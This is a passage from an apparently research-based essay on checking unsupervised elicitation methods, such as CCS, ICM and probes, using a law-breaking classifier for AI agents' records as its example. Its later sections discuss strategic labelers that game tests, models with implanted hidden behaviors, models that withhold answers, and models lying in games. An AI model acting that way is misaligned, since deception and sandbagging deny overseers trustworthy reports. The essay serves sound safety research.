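The easy set must also include examples where the rival features point to the wrong answer. The laboratory would need innocent records that mention large sums or sound evasive, and guilty ones that do neither. If truth had 255 rivals, and each gave the wrong answer on a random half of the easy examples, every label would eliminate about half the remaining rivals. After 15 labels, the expected number left would be 255 / 2¹⁵, or less than 0.01. If a rival gave the right answer on every easy example, no number of easy labels would eliminate it.

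A record counts as easy only if reviewers judge it correctly, so easy records can't distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that reports what reviewers believe. The training set would also need records that fooled reviewers, such as records of laundering that investigators later exposed.

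## When the outputs could be trusted and how to check them

Even if the laboratory collected a good set of easy examples, ran the best available method and got a score for every record, it wouldn't know how many scores were right, so any failure would probably go unnoticed.

The laboratory needs unsupervised elicitation only for records it can't label reliably, and it can't measure accuracy on those records. Suppose reviewers can judge 9,500 of 10,000 records correctly, and the classifier agrees with them on all 9,500. Its overall accuracy is then at least 95%, but its accuracy on the other 500 records, the ones the laboratory built it for, could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

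A laboratory can't confirm that labels are correct from a low CCS loss, a high ICM score or a rising majority-vote reward, because all three can accompany wrong labels. Consistency doesn't show that people are accurate either. Wen and colleagues report that the annotators on the blog-author task were perfectly consistent, yet the model outperformed them.

### What would have to be true

The laboratory would have good reason to trust the scores if seven conditions held. It can test some of these conditions without correct labels and others with a few correct labels.

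| Condition | Without correct labels | With a few correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the concept | No; steady answers to reworded questions are weak evidence | Yes, for the kinds of record that people can label |
| The prompt picks out that concept | Partly, by asking a rival question and comparing the answers | Yes, on records where the two questions have different answers |
| No rival feature is more predictable | Only for rivals that someone has thought of | Each label rules out the rivals that get it wrong |
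| The questions have answers the model can know | Partly, from low probabilities | Partly, by including questions that have no answer |
| The method copes with the share of each label | No, because the share is unknown | Roughly, if the labeled records are a random sample |
| The model starts out accurate enough | No | Yes overall, but not for every kind of record |
| The model isn't labeling strategically | Not yet | Not yet; it could label the known cases honestly |

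To test the prompt, the laboratory could score every record twice, once for "Did the agent break the law?" and once for "Would a reviewer object to this?". If the two sets of scores are nearly identical, either reviewers are almost always right or the model is answering the same question both times. The laboratory could tell which by checking the scores on a few records that once fooled reviewers. This comparison could have raised suspicion on LIAR, where most methods followed political leaning whichever question was in the prompt.

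With ICM, the laboratory can test a suspected rival directly by labeling the whole set by that feature, for instance by whether a record mentions a large sum, and computing the score U for those labels. If they score higher than the labels the search returned, the search avoided the rival only because it missed higher-scoring labels, and a longer search might return the rival.

Testing whether a question has an answer is harder, and a detector built on other data may not help. The probes in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, but probes trained on single questions failed on multi-turn conversations. The study does not settle whether models represent unknowable facts separately from other unanswerable questions. A detector trained on questions with missing details might therefore miss questions about unsettled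 law.

Measuring the model's initial accuracy takes more labels than one might expect. If the model is right on 60 of 100 randomly chosen records, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%, which is barely enough to show that a majority vote would push the model in the right direction. The laboratory also learns little from this sample about groups of records on which the model is usually wrong. If 30% of the records belong to such a group, the sample contains only about 30 of them, and the laboratory may not know that they have anything in common.

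### Adding a feature and watching the labels

Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts as sanity checks for future elicitation methods, along with a second way to score the results. The tester adds an irrelevant feature at random and measures how well the method's output matches that feature, as well as how well it matches the truth. The laboratory can't measure the match with the truth, but it can measure the match with a feature that it added itself:

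1. Copy the records. Add "An auditor found this suspicious" to a random half and "An auditor found this unremarkable" to the rest.
2. Run the whole method on the copies, including any training.
3. Count how often the verdict matches the auditor's opinion.

The auditor's opinions are random, so verdicts that ignore them will match them about half the time, no matter how many agents broke the law. With 1,000 records, chance alone would rarely push the match rate below 47% or above 53%. A rate of 60% would mean the method was following the auditor at least some of the time.

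Plotting a model's activations can reveal a problem that accuracy doesn't show. The PCA probe stayed accurate in the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, but when Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, the texts about companies had separated from the others, so a method could easily have grouped the texts by Alice's opinion. The disagreement among the CCS probes was another warning, because they differed only in their random starting points. A laboratory could check for unexplained groups and for disagreement among probes without any labels.

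Features already in the records take more care to test. If the laboratory suspects that its classifier reacts to evasive language, it could rewrite the agent's notes in a neutral tone and leave the transfers unchanged. The verdict should usually stay the same. The laboratory should also change a fact that matters, such as who owns the receiving account, and see whether the verdict changes. Without that second edit, a classifier that labels everything lawful would pass. Someone has to decide beforehand which edits should matter, since evasive notes can be real evidence of intent.

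Accuracy can fall a lot on such tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict several aspects of what a query would require of an AI system. The probes got every aspect right on 94% of ordinary test queries, but on only 60% of the 220 queries with misleading wording. They had evidently learned something beyond the wording, since a classifier that only counted words fell from 83% to 39%. Still, the ordinary test had made the probes look much more dependable than they were.

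These checks can expose a bad method, but a method that passes could still be bad, because the checks show only that it ignores the features somebody thought to test.

### Test sets that resemble the intended use

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data that presents the same difficulties as the most important uses, using either their published datasets or new ones. A test set for the law-breaking classifier would need full-length records, with violations in perhaps one of every hundred. It would also need some cases where the law is unsettled, naturally occurring rival features, and violations that ordinary reviewers miss but for which the researchers have correct labels.

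Researchers could get those labels from lay reviewers, who would judge each record in an hour, and specialists, who would take weeks and consult bank data. They would hide both sets of verdicts from the elicitation method, then look at the records on which the two groups disagree. If the method's answers match the lay reviewers' verdicts on those records, it is probably returning human beliefs. Each record would have to contain enough evidence for a capable model to reach the specialists' verdict. Otherwise, the model could fail the test just because it lacked information. The test also wouldn't detect mistakes that the specialists share.

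The test has to keep the correct labels out of every choice, not just out of the training data. Canavan and colleagues don't let the methods use information during training about which rival features are present, how common each label is, or which questions have objective answers. A stricter version would also fix the prompt, the layer, which end of the scale means "true", the stopping point and the cutoff before anyone looks at a label. Their own unsupervised probes had help with the layer and the direction.

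Even a fair test is mainly evidence about data similar to the data it used. After Anthropic's AI agents had improved weak-to-strong training on chat tasks, the company tried the agents' two best methods on math and code tasks that the agents hadn't seen. The best method recovered 94% of the performance gap on math and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on math but made the model worse at code. The laboratory would have no way to tell which of these results a method would give on its own records.

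*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) studied the related problem of using probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Simple probes on activations did well on data like their training data, but probes on more structured features were more robust when the benchmark changed. Probe quality also depended on how answers were judged correct, which by default was done by another language model. When a model labels the test set, its mistakes can carry over into the evaluation.

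Canavan and colleagues also caution that a method could do well on all of their own datasets and still fail on a real task with a difficulty nobody foresaw.

### Answers that arrive later

Some correct labels become available too late to train on. The laboratory could store its scores unchanged and compare them with the findings of investigations that finish a year later. The model can't have memorized findings that didn't exist when its training text ended, and nobody could have adjusted the method to fit them.

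Some correct answers never become known. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working AI system, notes that it includes only failures that people noticed before the study ended. The operators classified their own incidents, so the study is weak evidence about how common such failures are, but any record of past mistakes would also omit the ones nobody noticed.

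The classifier could make the gap worse. If the laboratory investigates only the agents the classifier flags, it will learn about false alarms but never about the violations the classifier missed. It would also need to investigate a random sample of unflagged records.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the classifier leaves 10,000 records unflagged. Experts review 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no violation. If a share q of the unflagged records are violations, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none is about

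(1 − q)³⁰⁰

When q is 1%, this probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean sample would therefore have been quite unlikely if more than about 1% of the records were violations. Statisticians call this 1% figure a 95% upper bound, and here it corresponds to about 100 missed cases.

The calculation assumes that the experts recognize every violation they read. If they recognize only a share r, each reviewed record reveals a violation with probability r × q, and the bound on q grows to about 1% divided by r:

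| Share of violations that reviewers recognize | Upper bound on violations | Possible missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 100 |
| Half | 2% | 200 |
| One in ten | 10% | 1,000 |
| None | No bound | Any number |

The last row should worry the laboratory most. If its reviewers always overlook payments split to avoid a report, a clean sample provides no evidence about such payments, however many records they read.

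The laboratory could estimate r by planting violations in the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch. This estimate only covers tricks that people know how to plant, and r could be much lower for tricks they don't know. Agreement between reviewers is a poorer substitute, because two reviewers who overlook the same trick will also agree. In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong* (2026), two people independently examined 60 suspected silent failures in security repairs by AI agents and agreed on 54. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.74, which is decent evidence that they were applying the same criteria.

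Reviews often start from cases that an automated check has already flagged, which leaves r unmeasured. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) ran deeper checks on AI-written patches that had passed basic tests. The checks flagged 252 suspected silent failures from 1,030 agent runs, and manual review confirmed 170. The reviewers could remove false alarms from those 252 but couldn't add failures that every check had missed.

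A tighter bound requires reviewing many more records. To be equally confident that fewer than about ten violations remain among the 10,000, the experts would have to review roughly 2,600 records and find no violations. They can review fewer if they concentrate on one suspected group. Suppose 500 of the unflagged records contain split payments. A random sample of 300 from the 10,000 would include about 15 of them, and finding no violations in those 15 would still allow for some 90 in the group. If the experts instead reviewed 150 records from that group and found no violations, the bound for the group would fall to about ten. Again, this works only if they can recognize the violations.

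The bound also covers only the records from which the laboratory drew the sample, so it doesn't cover new ways of breaking the law that agents may find next month. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with the risk of kinds of failure that testers haven't yet seen. Its main experiment used sessions from SWE-chat, a dataset of work by AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol described how each failed session went wrong, and the descriptions were grouped into 538 categories.

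Those categories depend on the model that described the failures. For 255 of the 993 sessions that the dataset's own scoring counted as failures, the study accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict instead, reasoning that the newer model was probably a better judge. That may be reasonable for software, but in the laboratory's case it would mean using one unvalidated judge to check another.

### What people still have to decide

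Wen and colleagues expect people to stay involved in training when ICM is used. They suggest that people write a *constitution*, a list of principles for the assistant. For each principle, ICM would label which of two responses follows it more closely, and a reward model trained on those labels would guide the assistant's training. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended, possibly with tools that help them judge difficult outputs.

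Checking whether the labels match the intended meaning of a principle is easier than judging every record, because people can know what they meant without knowing the facts of a case. The laboratory can decide whether "broke the law" includes a failed attempt, and which country's law applies when an agent in one country pays a supplier in another. It can then write pairs of short cases that differ only on one of these points and see whether the labels follow its decision. If they don't, it can reword the principle.

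A model that interprets a principle correctly in short cases may still misinterpret it in unusual records. According to *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), fixed tests tend to miss rare problems like this. The paper's method searches for broad categories of request, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to break a written specification of its character. A similar search could look for categories of record on which the classifier departs from the laboratory's definition. People would have to judge whether each departure was a mistake, and they might not be able to do so for the hardest records.

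### Testing for deception without reliable labels

None of these checks would reliably catch a strategic labeler that recognized a test. A detector of deceptive intent would help, but the laboratory would first need evidence that the detector works. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the labeled examples needed to test one. To label a statement as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

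A model's answer in a neutral setting isn't a reliable guide to what it believes elsewhere, because a prompt can change the belief. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, so a test that counted "I am Qwen" as a lie would penalize an honest mistake.

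Role-play causes a different error. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the scenarios from the MASK honesty benchmark in real use. Most of the models judged most of the scenarios much less plausible than real user instructions. If a model treats a scenario as fiction, its false statements may not be attempts to deceive anyone. The team acknowledges that asking the question may have made the models more suspicious.

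The workarounds only partly help. When a model writes down a plan to mislead someone, researchers can label it deceptive with little doubt. But if they take all their labels from written reasoning, they will count any deception without a written plan as honest, and they can't tell whether their detector has found deception or only the written plan. This matters for elicitation because the model often outputs a single word, with no reasoning to label. Researchers can also fine-tune a false belief into a model, but they still have to establish that the model holds it.

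In a game, researchers can at least tell which statements are false. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), models played a game with secret factions, and all 38 models tested lied about their faction when lying helped them win. However, Smith and colleagues' argument implies that a model that lies in a game may simply be playing the game.

Evaluators can get better evidence about a model's motives by changing its situation. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) advises them to vary incentives and oversight and compare how the model behaves. The planted-goal experiment would do this by changing what the model is told about its labels. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If an agent calls an account safe while moving its own funds out of it, that is some evidence that it doesn't believe the account is safe.

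Researchers now have more models for testing these ideas. Anthropic's AuditBench contains 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviors, so researchers can compare an auditor's conclusions with known answers. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues released a reasoning model that withholds answers it could give, which lets researchers measure how much an elicitation method recovers (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026). Neither project appears to have tested ICM or CCS.

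### Cases that remain untested

No later publication appears to have used Canavan and colleagues' datasets, so the gaps in their tests remain. They used base models without fine-tuning them. Other teams have fine-tuned models on labels the models generated themselves, but mostly on balanced benchmarks where every question had an answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) fine-tunes a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good the oversight is, and then asks for the verdict an ideal evaluator would give. This might draw out knowledge that ordinary reviewers lack, or it might produce what people imagine an ideal evaluator would say. A test with lay reviewers and specialists could help distinguish the two.

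The lack of tests with written reasoning is an equally important gap. Repeating the math tests with reasoning would be simple for prompting methods, but it is less clear what a probe would measure. If the model has just written that the agent is innocent, the difference between "Yes" and "No" may mostly reflect which word fits that conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true.

For large commercial models, the main evidence is still Wen and colleagues' trial with Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. It tested whether ICM could train a good assistant, but not whether ICM would resist a misleading feature or a one-sided training set. Outside researchers can't easily test for these problems, because probes require access to a model's activations, which companies usually keep private. Developers could, but artificial tests would still have limits. In an August 2026 report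 on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic cautioned that its evaluations were only proxies for real-world misalignment.

Some of this research already has institutional support. Canavan and colleagues did their study through MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which also supported members of Rahn and colleagues' team. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want more research on how a model's beliefs persist across contexts. That research would help with hidden goals but wouldn't show how fine-tuned or reasoning models handle the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues have published their code and data, so a team with access to such models could start with the existing tests.
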